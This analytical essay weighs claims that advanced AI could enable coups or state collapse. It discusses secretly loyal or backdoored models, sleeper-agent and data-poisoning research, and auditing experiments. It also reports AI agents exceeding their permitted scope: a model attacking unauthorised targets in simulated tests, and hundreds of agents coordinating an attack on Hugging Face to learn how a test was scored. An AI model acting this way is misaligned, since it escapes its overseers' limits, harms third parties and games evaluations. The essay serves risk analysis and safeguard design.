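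Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, accepts much of Singh's theory but thinks it leaves out ideology and civilians. Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and his statistics begin in 1950. Orbach looks at two earlier failed coups. In Germany in July 1944, the conspirators and their opponents both assumed that soldiers would not turn against Hitler while he was alive. Once it was clear he had survived, assurances that the whole army had joined the plot stopped working. In Japan in February 1936, some undecided officers seemed ready to join the rebels until the emperor ordered the army to put them down.

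Turkey's 2016 coup attempt is a problem for Singh's theory. The plotters took over major broadcasters, but President Erdoğan addressed the nation through an aide's phone, and crowds surrounded the tanks. Orbach concludes that plotters can no longer hope to control all the channels through which people learn what is happening. Singh's own account of a failed coup in Ghana in 1967 is also a problem. The Strategy Bridge notes that the plotters there created plenty of confusion but lost when loyal mid-level officers arrested them.

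Expectations seem to explain much of what undecided soldiers do. But a few soldiers who are willing to act whatever the odds can stop a coup, and so can a leader whose authority the plotters cannot imitate.

### What rival armed forces do

Many rulers protect themselves by keeping a presidential guard, a militarised police force or a militia outside the army's chain of command. Political scientists call this counterbalancing. Erica De Bruin compared its effects across many countries and found that coup attempts are less likely to succeed against rulers who have such forces. Plotters in the army cannot easily give orders to the rival force or predict what it will do.

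Counterbalancing can also provoke the coups it is meant to prevent. De Bruin finds that creating a new rival force raises the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, because officers resent losing money and status. A coup is more likely to turn into a civil war when an armed rival resists it. Most of the states that collapsed had militias loyal to the ruler personally, so a force that protects the ruler may still weaken the state.

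AI-controlled weapons could become a rival force of this kind. A plotter would have more people to win over if several commanders each controlled some of the weapons, whereas if a president controlled them all, they would be closer to a personal guard. De Bruin's findings suggest that the president would be in particular danger while building such a force, because officers who saw their influence disappearing would have a reason to act before it was ready.

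### The argument for AI-enabled coups

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar estimate that by 2030 AI companies could run millions or billions of copies of the superhuman AI they have in mind, each working around the clock. They also expect machines to do physical work, and cite a rough estimate that the running cost of a humanoid robot could fall from $18 an hour to below $1 with mass production. These are projections, and robots would need substantial technical progress to replace people at all tasks.

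**Singular loyalty.** Unlike human staff, an AI workforce with a singular loyalty would not refuse orders, resign or warn others. Forethought accepts that AI systems will not have such loyalties by default and that there will be pressure to make them follow the law. But it worries that a head of state could cite his lawful authority over the armed forces to justify demanding that their AI systems obey him. In one of the report's scenarios, an army under pressure from a foreign rival buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state. Nobody has settled which takes priority when the two conflict, so the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders.

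The same kind of loyalty could help a ruler keep power after a coup. Davidson tells AXRP about a military government in Ghana that had to hand power back because much of society would not cooperate. A ruler with AI workers might not need that cooperation. Replacing that cooperation would take far more automation than the coup itself, because the machines would have to run an economy as well as hold a capital.

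**Secret loyalty.** The report considers the head of a leading AI company the most likely person to plant a secret loyalty. At present this would take a lot of technical work by people who might notice or object. If AI systems took over that work, an executive could have them build the loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to the next. Years later, an army might buy weapons designed or controlled by one of these models. The argument requires every generation to preserve the loyalty and every audit to miss it. The report acknowledges that detection will also improve, but warns that auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are checking, or too little access to its models.

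**Exclusive access.** Advanced AI would give a small group less of an advantage if its opponents had it too. The report gives several reasons why they might not. Training costs are rising, so fewer companies may be able to compete. A government might merge the leading projects for security. And once AI can do AI research, the leading company might get further ahead of its rivals. Inside that company, AI could replace the researchers who now use its newest models, leaving only executives or senior officials with access.

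These three conditions can reinforce one another. AI systems that openly obey a company's chief executive could build secret loyalties into later models. A model could also do poor work for most users while working at full ability for whoever it is secretly loyal to.

Singular loyalties, secret loyalties and exclusive access all require far more capable AI than existed in April 2025. The first two also require governments or armed forces to deploy that AI on a large scale. Exclusive access does not, so a group could in principle use it to seize power earlier, but only if its AI is so much better than everyone else's that it can make up for having no troops.

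### Which routes need an automated army

The report describes four ways to seize power with military AI and two that resemble older coups. The judgements in the last column of the table are based on the report's descriptions.

| Route | Main condition | Must the armed forces already be automated? | AI needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leader orders military AI to act | Singular loyalty | Yes | Machines that can replace soldiers |
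| Military AI obeys a hidden master | Secret loyalty | Yes | The same, with a loyalty that survives testing |
| A group hacks military AI | Exclusive access | Yes | Hacking ability far ahead of the defenders' |
| A group secretly builds its own force | Exclusive access | No | AI and robots that can design and make weapons almost without people |
| Officers use AI in an otherwise ordinary coup | Exclusive access or secret loyalty | No | AI advisers that much of the army trusts |
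| A leader dismantles checks on his power | Singular loyalty or exclusive access | No | Cheap AI labour at first, and superhuman political strategy in the extreme case |

The ordinary military coup in the table follows Singh's theory closely. In the report's scenario, most of an army relies on the same AI adviser, and plotters tamper with it to convince everyone that the coup already has broad support. Officers would then make the same mistake at the same time. An army that used several advisers, or whose officers could check with one another, would be harder to fool.

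The last row seems the most plausible for a rich democracy. Leaders already in office caused about three-quarters of the democratic breakdowns in Treisman's Freedom House count, and Davidson also considers mature democracies much better protected against soldiers than against their own executives. Such a leader needs officials who will watch opponents, enforce laws selectively and keep quiet about it, rather than robots to hold the capital. Some of that work involves reading and sorting documents, which AI could do long before it could replace an infantry battalion. The report adds that governments that rely on revenue from AI companies might have less reason to please their citizens.

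AI removes the check on a leader only when it lets him do without people who might refuse his orders. An official who uses AI to work faster can still refuse. A ministry's purchase of AI tools is therefore weak evidence that AI lets a small group seize a state. It would be much stronger evidence if the ministry had replaced the staff who approve surveillance or supervise elections with AI.

### How far armed forces have automated

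No army has replaced soldiers on the scale that the military routes in the table require. Drones have spread quickly in the war in Ukraine, where they cause a large share of the casualties, and some can follow a target by themselves during the final approach. But people still choose most of the targets, fly most of the drones and repair them. Ukraine has set up a separate branch of its armed forces for unmanned systems, with its own commanders and soldiers.

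The US Defense Department's Replicator programme, announced in 2023, aimed to field thousands of autonomous systems by August 2025 but had delivered hundreds by then. Department policy requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not ban fully autonomous weapons.

To measure progress toward an AI-enabled coup, it is more useful to count the people who would have to agree before a force large enough to hold a capital could act than to count drones. A thousand drones with a thousand pilots need a thousand people to obey. If one operator can direct a hundred drones, the same force needs only ten operators, even though a human is still involved in every attack. Armies seldom publish such figures, so outsiders may find out late that the number of people needed has become small.

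### How concentrated access to frontier AI is

When the report came out, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Since then xAI has matched or beaten them on some tests, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have released capable models that anyone can download and run. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2025 that the best downloadable models were on average about three months behind the best models overall.

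The AI industry is still concentrated, but no single project is far ahead of the rest. A three-month lead gives a plotter little advantage while human researchers are making the progress. It could matter much more if AI did the research and made years of progress in those months, as the report predicts.

Access within the industry has moved closer to what the report warned of. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from the public because of its hacking ability, and gave it to a limited group of organisations to help secure their software. The decision fits the report's advice to share such abilities with defenders before releasing them widely. It also shows that developers will hold back their most capable systems for safety reasons, so outsiders can't assume that the best public model is the best that exists.

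Dozens of organisations had the model, and many Anthropic employees had worked on it, so this was not exclusive access in the report's sense. A better warning sign would be a company where only a few executives could use the newest model, or where nobody else could see what they used it for.

### Planting and finding hidden aims

Researchers have already trained hidden behaviour into language models. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, built models that wrote computer code with security flaws when a particular cue appeared in their instructions, and safe code otherwise. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 altered documents among the training data could plant a simple hidden trigger in models of quite different sizes, though the trigger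 only made the models produce nonsense.

Both results fall well short of a secret loyalty. A secretly loyal model would have to work out who its master is, judge when to act and deceive investigators for years, whereas these models only react to a fixed cue. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar themselves describe the deception that people could train into models in 2025 as basic and easy to discover.

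The best test of detection is an experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025), whose work the report says auditors should build on. They trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's inner workings and training data found the objective. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, did not find it.

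The experiment gives some hope that audits can work, and strong reason to insist that auditors get access. But the teams knew there was something to find, and no powerful developer was trying to stop them from finding it. An auditor of a real company would usually have neither advantage. The existing evidence makes it plausible that someone could plant a secret loyalty in a model, but does not show that the loyalty could survive several generations of models and a determined investigation.

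### Objections to the argument

If several companies have similar AI, each can check the others' models and sell to the plotters' opponents. Forethought replies that company executives or senior officials could still exploit their positions, and that a small lead could grow quickly. Competition seems a strong defence against secret loyalties and hacking, because both depend on the plotters being much more capable than anyone trying to detect them. It is weaker against a president who openly demands obedience from every supplier.

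A private army would also need factories, electricity, parts and explosives, which neighbours or satellites might detect. Davidson and his co-authors agree that today this would make secrecy virtually impossible, but they argue that AI could design weapons in months and that robots could make them without human workers who might talk. In their scenario, though, the company has raised trillions of dollars and built factories full of general-purpose robots before it begins. The government has therefore had time to notice a huge industrial power forming, though perhaps not to guess its purpose. This route seems to belong near the end of any period of rapid AI progress.

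Another objection is that most soldiers would still be human. "AI-Enabled Coups" answers that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions. Davidson suggests that 10 per cent of AI systems could be enough if the other 90 per cent did nothing in a constitutional crisis. But whether they do nothing depends partly on how people design them. A system trained to defend the lawful government would not switch sides just because it expected the plotters to win.

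Soldiers may also behave differently when facing machines. The officers in Singh's study often gave way because they did not want to kill fellow soldiers or lose their own men in a pointless fight. Soldiers might be more willing to fire on a drone because shooting it down does not kill a comrade, or less willing because it will shoot back without hesitation. No past coup shows which effect would matter more, so a forecast that relies on soldiers giving way to machines should have wide margins of error.

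The last objection is that armies test what they buy and that the law forbids them from taking part in coups. Davidson replies on the AXRP podcast that current law might allow military robots to be programmed to follow the commander-in-chief. A war could also shorten testing, and if a secret loyalty was in the model before the army got involved, careful procurement might come too late to prevent it.

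The historical argument also has a gap, because Singh doesn't know why established democracies have so few coups. Their soldiers may regard the government as legitimate, or their institutions may catch plots early. If soldiers' loyalty protects these countries, replacing soldiers with AI removes that protection. If the protection comes mostly from institutions, AI systems that log every order might make plots easier to catch. The argument relies mainly on the first explanation, which is plausible, but the data have not established it.

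### The safeguards that Forethought proposes

The most direct proposal is that AI systems should refuse to help with coups, whoever asks. Developers would write this rule into the published documents that describe how their models should behave, and independent testers would look for situations in which the models broke it. For military AI, different officers would control different groups of weapons, or several people would have to approve major orders. Another proposal is a remote off-switch that does not depend on the AI's own judgement. A more tentative one is to ban autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens.

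Other proposals aim to keep any one developer from becoming indispensable. Armed forces would buy AI from several independent projects, since weapons from two makers that relied on the same model could share any hidden loyalty built into it. Auditors would have access to training data and models' internals, and no executive could bypass the security rules alone. Companies would tell legislators from all the major parties what their most capable systems could do.

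Some of these measures have drawbacks. The paper acknowledges that a model which refuses too many ambiguous requests would be less useful, and that laws can be unclear in the crises that matter. Giving more people access to dangerous abilities also makes theft and misuse more likely. As a compromise, the paper proposes that several government bodies oversee military AI while keeping it away from the public.

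### What developers and governments have adopted

Anthropic has come closest to adopting the proposed rule for model behaviour. Its constitution, published in January 2026, sets out how its Claude models should think and act, and forbids them to help any person or group seize illegitimate and extreme control over society. It compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and applies the principle even to requests from Anthropic. The constitution covers the company's general models but not some that it trains for specialised uses. Under OpenAI's published rules, its models should not be used to undermine people's participation in civic life, a restriction more relevant to backsliding than to a military seizure.

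Outsiders can easily check a model's behaviour against a published rule, but they cannot tell from this whether the developer keeps another version of the model without the rule. Such a rule works best together with the audits and access controls that Forethought recommends, but there is much less public evidence about those.

Governments have mostly legislated against dangers other than a seizure of power. A California law signed in September 2025 requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. It also protects employees who report serious dangers. These provisions could help expose a plot, although the law's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention seizing power. The European Union's AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, and these systems matter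 most for four of the six routes.

In 2025 the US Defense Department signed military AI contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Having several suppliers reduces the risk that a secret loyalty built into one developer's models could give someone control of all the military's AI. It also makes it easier for a government to replace a supplier that refuses a request.

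In early 2026 the Defense Department wanted the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The company argued that current models were not reliable enough to control such weapons. In late February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, moved to label the company a supply chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, which it said included similar limits. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation.

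The dispute was about surveillance and reliability, but it matters here even if nobody was planning a coup. Forethought had argued that contract terms were a promising safeguard because a government cannot change them on its own. That is still formally true, but the government was able to drop the supplier and punish it for insisting on its terms. A contract is therefore likely to restrain a determined president only if other suppliers hold to the same limits, or if courts or the legislature stop him from punishing suppliers that do.

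## Testing the claim that AI stops a government from functioning

A government with a loyal army could still lose control of a country if its courts, tax offices and payment systems stopped working. AI might cause this by producing more lawsuits, applications and transactions than officials can handle, or by helping hackers shut down the computers that officials depend on. Either could do great harm without ending a state's authority, so testing the claim requires asking how much would have to fail, and for how long, before the government lost control.

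### How much a state can lose

Under the forecast question's definition, a state has collapsed only if no one can tax, police or make binding rules over most of its territory for six months. States have survived long interruptions to parts of this work. Belgium went 541 days without forming a new government in 2010 and 2011, while caretaker ministers ran the country under existing laws. In the autumn of 2025, a budget dispute closed much of the US federal government for 43 days, and hundreds of thousands of employees worked without pay. Many courts stopped holding jury trials for months in 2020 because of the pandemic.

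Somalia's state collapsed partly because it could no longer pay its soldiers and officials properly. A treasury that cannot pay the army for months might start that process, but a breakdown in a planning office does not. The American employees had good reason to stay because they expected back pay from a rich government. Soldiers in a poor country at war might leave much sooner.

### Hammond's route from cheap AI to failed states

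Hammond starts from the economist Ronald Coase's explanation of why companies exist. A business that hires a contractor for every task has to find the contractors, bargain with them and check their work. When that costs too much, it employs people instead. The second of Hammond's *AI and Leviathan* essays for the Foundation for American Innovation applies this idea to governments. Factories and their neighbours could in principle negotiate over smoke, but having a government tax the polluters is cheaper.

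AI could make the bargaining and checking much cheaper, which would let private groups do for themselves some of what governments now do for them. Hammond expects these groups to adopt AI faster than governments, partly for legal reasons. For example, if AI became a nearly perfect lie detector, the US Constitution would still protect people from having to incriminate themselves, but most private organisations would be free to use it on anyone who walked in.

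Cheap AI would also send more work to public offices. In the Center for Humane Technology interview *The Narrow Path*, Hammond compares the result to a denial-of-service attack, in which hackers send a website so many requests that it stops responding. If everyone had an AI lawyer, valid claims alone could overwhelm courts that did not adopt AI judges in some form. People would then take their disputes to private arbitrators and buy more of their security and schooling from companies.

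In Hammond's 2023 scenario, in the third essay, lawsuits swamp the courts and regulators lose track of the economy between 2032 and 2035. In the late 2030s, the federal government hands more and more of its administration to contractors. Some countries become failed states, but only after 2040, and the United States escapes that description only because parts of it still flourish under local rule. The scenario therefore places state failure after the forecast question closes at the end of 2036. Hammond does expect the transition to be much faster than earlier ones, so he might now choose earlier dates.

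The step from private services to failed states is the weakest part of the argument. A private arbitrator can decide a dispute, but the winner still needs a public court if the loser refuses to pay. A neighbourhood can buy drones that recognise burglars, as Hammond predicts, but it will probably want the police to make the arrests. A government that no longer inspects farms or forecasts the weather can still tax, police and make rules. It would lose those powers only if it lost control of its contractors or lost territory to armed groups. Hammond's scenario includes roving militias in the countryside, but he does not explain how they defeat the army.

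Hammond also predicts that tax revenue will fall as AI accountants make their clients' affairs too complicated to audit, which is closer to a known cause of collapse. Audits in the United States have already become rare for other reasons. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress, found that the Internal Revenue Service audited 0.9 per cent of individual returns for 2010 and 0.25 per cent for 2019. Federal revenue still grew by more than half in cash terms between those years. Employers deduct most income tax before workers receive their wages, so the government collects it without auditing many people. That protection would weaken if income moved from wages to capital, a shift Hammond also predicts.

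### The narrow corridor

Bullock and colleagues explain the same fear using a theory by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, which holds that liberty survives only while the state and society are about equally strong and keep each other in check. Acemoglu and Robinson call this balance the narrow corridor. A country can leave it when the state becomes too strong relative to society (the despotic Leviathan) or too weak (the absent Leviathan).

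A government can regulate only what it can measure. AI could let a tax office examine millions of transactions as they happen. It could also help people hide money in structures too complex to trace, and billions of AI agents might generate more activity than any official could follow. Bullock and colleagues call this a "legibility arms race". They think the state will weaken if AI spreads faster among citizens and companies than in government, but they do not estimate how far ahead citizens and companies would have to be.

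The best historical measurement in Hammond's essays suggests the opposite. He cites the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso, who studied the spread of railways and telegraph lines across the United States between 1817 and 1905. As it became easier for politicians to monitor distant officials, the federal bureaucracy grew. Companies used railways and telegraphs too, so a technology that strengthens private business can also strengthen the state. Hammond leaves open whether AI will enlarge or shrink bureaucracies. He expects weaker governments mainly because of constitutional limits and slow adoption.

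### What the printing press did to states

Hammond's "null hypothesis" is that widely available AI will be at least as destabilising as the printing press. His main example, in the first essay, is the English Civil War, which began in 1642. Gutenberg was printing in Mainz by about 1450, nearly two centuries earlier. Hammond acknowledges the gap and replies that the war came just as the output of printed matter began to rise sharply.

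Even if printing caused every upheaval from Martin Luther's protest in 1517 to the end of the Thirty Years' War in 1648, those upheavals were spread over 131 years. If printing had brought each country one extra civil war in that time, the chance of such a war in an average decade would have been about 7 per cent. AI may well spread much faster than the press did, but a forecaster who shortens the timetable for that reason is adding an assumption that the history of printing cannot support.

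Printing did change people's allegiances. In *Printing and Protestants* (2014), the economist Jared Rubin found that cities with a press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. He used each city's distance from Mainz to account for the possibility that printers had settled in cities that would have turned Protestant anyway.

The English war also had causes that owed little to printing. Charles I ruled for eleven years without calling a parliament and raised money that no parliament had approved. The Scots then rebelled against the prayer book he tried to impose on them, and the cost of fighting them forced him to summon Parliament. When a rebellion broke out in Ireland in 1641, neither the king nor Parliament trusted the other with command of the army. Hammond dates the near-collapse of press controls to 1643, after the fighting had begun. Pamphlets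 had been multiplying since 1641, when Parliament abolished the court that enforced censorship, but the king had already lost control of Parliament by then, so some of the increase in printing was a result of the crisis.

Comparison with other countries weakens the case further. Jack Goldstone, first author on the four-predictor instability model, studied several crises of the period in *Revolution and Rebellion in the Early Modern World* (1991). China's Ming dynasty fell in 1644, centuries after the Chinese began printing books. Rebels deposed Ottoman sultans in 1622 and 1648, although Ottoman Muslims hardly used the press until the eighteenth century. Goldstone attributes these crises and the English one mainly to population growth, which raised prices, emptied treasuries and left too many elites competing for too few posts.

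The English state also survived. Parliament won the war partly because it taxed effectively, and the excise duty it introduced in 1643 long outlasted the war. Hammond himself says that the press eventually helped to consolidate the modern nation-state. If printing is a guide, AI might contribute to changes of regime over several generations, and states might then become stronger.

### What the taxi example shows

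Hammond's modern example is the arrival of Uber and Lyft. He writes that taxis' share of trips in markets like New York City fell from roughly 90 per cent to roughly 10 per cent within about five years. He concludes that control of the market passed from a public commission to private platforms.

The taxi commission still exists, and it licenses the drivers who work for the apps. In 2018 the city stopped issuing most new licences for their vehicles, and the commission set a minimum rate of pay for app drivers. The app companies beat the taxi owners, and for several years they grew faster than the commission could regulate them, which shows that an agency can quickly fall behind. The example is poor evidence about whether a state can lose authority altogether, because a taxi commission does not collect a country's taxes or command its police.

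### Floods of AI-written lawsuits

The best measurements of overload so far come from American federal courts. Anand Shah of MIT and Joshua Levy of the University of Southern California examined more than 4.5 million civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. According to TechSpot, they found that people without lawyers filed 16.8 per cent of the cases in the 2025 fiscal year, up from a long-term average of about 11 per cent. *The New Pro Se*, a separate analysis of about 2.8 million filings, found that this share rose from 11.33 to 16.94 per cent after AI chatbots became widely available, and the rise remained after adjusting for earlier trends.

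Shah and Levy also ran 200 complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026 through a detector of AI-written text. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) gives the results:

| Year of complaint | Share that the detector flagged as containing AI-written text |
|---|---|
| 2019–2022 | 0.1% |
| 2024 | 3.5% |
| 2025 | 10.5% |
| Early 2026 | 18% |

Such detectors have a reputation for mistakes, but this one flagged only about one in 800 complaints from the years when hardly anyone could have used a chatbot, so false alarms cannot explain much of the later rise. The sample for each year is small, though, so the true figure for early 2026 could be between about 13 and 23 per cent.

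AI is probably responsible for much of the increase in lawsuits, but nobody has isolated its effect. MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* notes that the increase is clearest in simple disputes, such as those over consumer credit, where a chatbot would be most useful to someone without a lawyer. *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) cites a law firm's finding that employment suits by people without lawyers rose by 49 per cent in 2025. Shah and Levy's paper had not yet been peer-reviewed when Bloomberg Law's *Wake Up Call* (2026) covered it in May.

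If people with lawyers filed as many suits as before, the rise from 11 to 16.8 per cent in the share filed without lawyers means about 63 per cent more of those suits, but only 7 per cent more suits in total. The courts' work has grown faster than the number of suits. In their first 180 days, suits by people without lawyers generated 158 per cent more entries in court records in 2025 than before AI. If those suits used to make up 11 per cent of the courts' work, total work has risen by about 17 per cent. Courts that could handle only the old load would then take about six years to fall one year further behind.

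Patrick Schiltz, the chief federal trial judge in Minnesota, has called the surge an existential threat, as ArentFox Schiff's *AI-Powered Pro Se Litigation Is Flooding Federal Courts* reports. It may well be one for courts as people know them, where a judge reads every filing, but it would take a much larger surge to threaten the state. India has more than 50 million pending cases, and some of its civil suits last for decades, yet its government still taxes and polices over a billion people. None of the conditions that Lambach and colleagues linked to state collapse concerns slow courts.

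Courts also have a defence that a website lacks, because they make many of the rules about what they must answer. Judges can fine people who file invented citations, require people who abuse the system to get permission before suing again, and hear urgent criminal cases first. Plaintiffs without lawyers lost 96 per cent of the time between 1998 and 2017, according to a study cited in ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*, so judges will be tempted to dismiss such suits quickly, which would hurt people with good claims. A court that protects itself by shutting out the poor keeps its authority but loses some legitimacy, and no study has measured how much legitimacy a government can lose and still function.

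New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments the Federal Communications Commission received in 2017 about its internet rules were fake. The commission went ahead with its decision anyway. That was before modern chatbots, and most of the fakes were easy to recognise as copies of one another. AI can now make every comment different, which would make it harder for an agency to learn what the public thinks but does not stop the agency from issuing a rule.

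### When governments use AI themselves

Governments can use AI to deal with the extra work. The US Treasury credited machine learning with helping it recover about $1 billion in cheque fraud in the 2024 fiscal year. British officials tested an AI tool that sorted more than 2,000 responses to a public consultation into themes, and its results were close to those of people who sorted them by hand.

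The evidence on ordinary office work is less clear. In a British trial in late 2024, 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft's AI assistant and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade ran its own evaluation and found no solid evidence that staff had become more productive. Bullock and colleagues describe a fraud detection system that correctly identified fake companies, but the tax department was slow to act because it had no procedure for following up the results. Both findings support Hammond's view that governments will benefit little from AI unless they change how they work.

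Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi criticise that view, and Bullock and colleagues in particular, in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Bullock and colleagues imagine a single AI system doing all of an agency's work, or AI officials weighing every trade-off without emotion. Farrell and Shalizi object that many such trade-offs have no correct answer to calculate. In the 1930s, for example, the agency that ran American public works had to choose between immediate help for the unemployed and stimulating the wider economy. Officials at every level settle such conflicts by negotiating with one another and revising their aims, and more computing power does not determine which aim should matter more.

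Farrell and Shalizi also doubt that AI will let rulers see everything that happens in their country. Local officials in China already manipulate the statistics their superiors use to judge them, and they could learn to manipulate the documents an AI system reads. A dictatorship that punishes open dissent also has few examples of it to use in training a machine to predict the next protest.

If they are right, governments face a danger that Hammond's argument mostly overlooks. A government might dismiss experienced staff because it expects AI to replace them, then find that it cannot. Shortly after Donald Trump's election in 2024, one of the two writers asked someone close to DOGE, Elon Musk's programme of government cuts, whether firing so many experts would harm national security. The person replied that it would not matter, because AI as capable as people would arrive in 2026 and the government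 would have to eliminate most of the posts anyway. The federal civilian workforce shrank by roughly a tenth in 2025. AI was only one reason, and the federal government still taxes and polices. But staff cuts made in expectation of AI can reduce state capacity within months, much faster than a growing backlog of lawsuits can.

### What states have lost to cyberattacks

Cyberattacks seem a more direct threat than overload because they can stop a public service overnight. The best-known attacks on government services and national infrastructure lasted between an hour and about ten weeks.

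| Attack | What failed | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, April–May 2007 | Websites of the government, banks and newspapers | Repeated interruptions over about three weeks |
| Ukraine, December 2015 | Electricity for about 225,000 customers | Up to six hours |
| Ukraine, December 2016 | About a fifth of Kyiv's electricity | About an hour |
| Ukraine, June 2017 | Computers in ministries, banks, transport and many companies | Days for most services, longer for some firms |
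| Costa Rica, April–June 2022 | Tax and customs systems, then health records | About eight weeks for taxes and nearly ten for customs |

The attacks on Estonia followed riots over the government's decision to move a Soviet war memorial. The country already did much of its banking and administration online. Officials blocked most traffic from abroad until the attacks died down, so people outside the country could not reach Estonian sites, but those inside mostly could. The largest bank's online service was down for only an hour or two at a time. Police contained the riots within a few days, and no ministry lost the ability to give orders.

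In Ukraine in 2015, engineers restored the power by driving to the substations and switching it back on by hand. The 2017 attack, which the United States and Britain blamed on the Russian military, destroyed data on perhaps a tenth of the country's computers and spread around the world. The White House put the total damage at $10 billion, but Ukraine's government continued to function. Since 2022 Russia has combined hacking with missile strikes and a full-scale invasion, and Ukraine still collects taxes and pays its army.

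Costa Rica came closest of these countries to losing a basic function of the state. A criminal gang called Conti broke into the finance ministry's systems and demanded a ransom, which the government refused to pay. Customs officers went back to paper, and containers piled up at the ports. The payroll system was also down, so officials repeated the previous month's payments, and thousands of teachers received too little or nothing. The new president, Rodrigo Chaves, declared a national emergency on his first day in office in May. At the end of that month another gang attacked the social security agency, and hospitals postponed tens of thousands of appointments.

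Conti did not overthrow the government, although it had announced that it meant to. Police and courts kept working, companies paid some of their taxes late or through banks, and foreign governments and technology companies helped to rebuild the systems. The damage to tax collection was serious but partial. It lasted about two months, and it would have had to last six to count toward state collapse.

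These countries all had working governments and foreign allies. A weaker state might have recovered more slowly, but the states closest to collapse usually rely less on computers, so a cyberattack would disrupt them less. The most exposed countries are rich ones, where people expect payments to go through immediately and few officials remember how to do their jobs on paper.

### Whether attackers could keep a system down

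In most of these attacks, the defenders repaired a system and then had time to strengthen it. An attacker who wanted to end a government's authority would have to break the system again and again. The share of time that a system is out of service is:

Share of time down = repair time ÷ (repair time + working time before the next successful attack)

Costa Rica took eight weeks to restore its tax system. If attackers could have broken it again after every four weeks of normal service, it would have been down two-thirds of the time (8 ÷ (8 + 4)). If AI also helped defenders cut the repair time to two weeks, it would have been down a third of the time.

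AI could therefore matter most by making skilled attackers plentiful. A gang with a dozen experts has to choose its targets and move on, whereas one with thousands of capable AI agents might keep attacking the same ministry for months. The ministry would have agents too, and its defenders can see inside their own systems. But they would have to install every fix without interrupting the service, and public offices are often slow to install them.

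### What AI agents did to computer systems in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has found that AI is rapidly getting better at hacking. In the spring of 2026 it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network that it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours to take over. The model took over the whole network in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done, but the simulation had no defenders.

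A later test raised questions about whether AI models can be controlled, as well as how skilled they are. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the institute gave it a hacking task, run entirely in simulation, with OpenAI's safeguards against cyberattacks switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that in 29.2 per cent of runs the model went beyond its task and completed an attack on targets it had no permission to touch, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

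AI agents also broke into real systems in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. Its main purpose seems to have been to find out how the test was scored.

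According to the Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had broken into three organisations during tests the company had set up wrongly. One of the models released malicious software that ran on 15 systems. In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI agents had probed US government websites over the summer. Probing a site means looking for a way in, which is much less serious than disabling a ministry.

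The incidents make one part of the danger more believable than the tests alone could, because hundreds of agents cooperated against a real company without being told to. But they did not shut down a public service, and there is no sign that they could have held on to the systems for long against a determined effort to remove them. The agents were also trying to do well in a test, whereas an attacker who disabled a government's payroll would want to do damage.

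### An attack on many systems at once

Past cyberattacks are weak evidence of what would happen if a country lost its tax, payroll, telephone and electricity systems at the same time. Costa Rica's officials could return to paper because the banks, phones and power still worked. Estonia and Costa Rica could also call on foreign experts who had no similar emergency at home. If the same attack hit thirty countries at once, far fewer experts would be free to help other countries, and those at work might be unable to phone one another.

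Simultaneous failures are very unlikely if the systems fail independently. If four systems each have a 1 per cent chance of being down on a given day, the chance that all four are down is 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million. If all four rely on the same software, and there is a 1 per cent chance that a fault in it stops them all, simultaneous failure is about a million times more likely. In July 2024, for example, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers worldwide, including some at airlines, hospitals and emergency call centres. That was an accident, and the company published a fix within hours, whereas an attacker would try to prevent the repair.

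The security institute's tests measure whether an AI model can take over one network, usually without defenders, and the AI incidents of 2026 involved a handful of organisations. Neither shows how many networks AI agents could attack successfully at the same time, or how long they could keep control of them. Adding up the damage from single attacks would not show this either, because repairs to one system often depend on another. The most useful evidence would come from exercises in which a government tried to pay its soldiers and police for a month with its main computers, telephones and banks all out of action.

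## Testing the claim that AI persuasion and false reports set off revolt

Crowds brought down the governments of Bangladesh in 2024 and Nepal in 2025, although both countries still had armies and working ministries. AI might make such uprisings more common. A chatbot could turn many people against their rulers, or a fake AI-generated video could convince them that the army had already changed sides.

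A message can push people toward revolt by changing what they think of the government, helping those who already dislike it act together, or convincing people that it has already fallen. These effects need separate tests because the size of a crowd can depend more on what people expect others to do than on what they think of the government.

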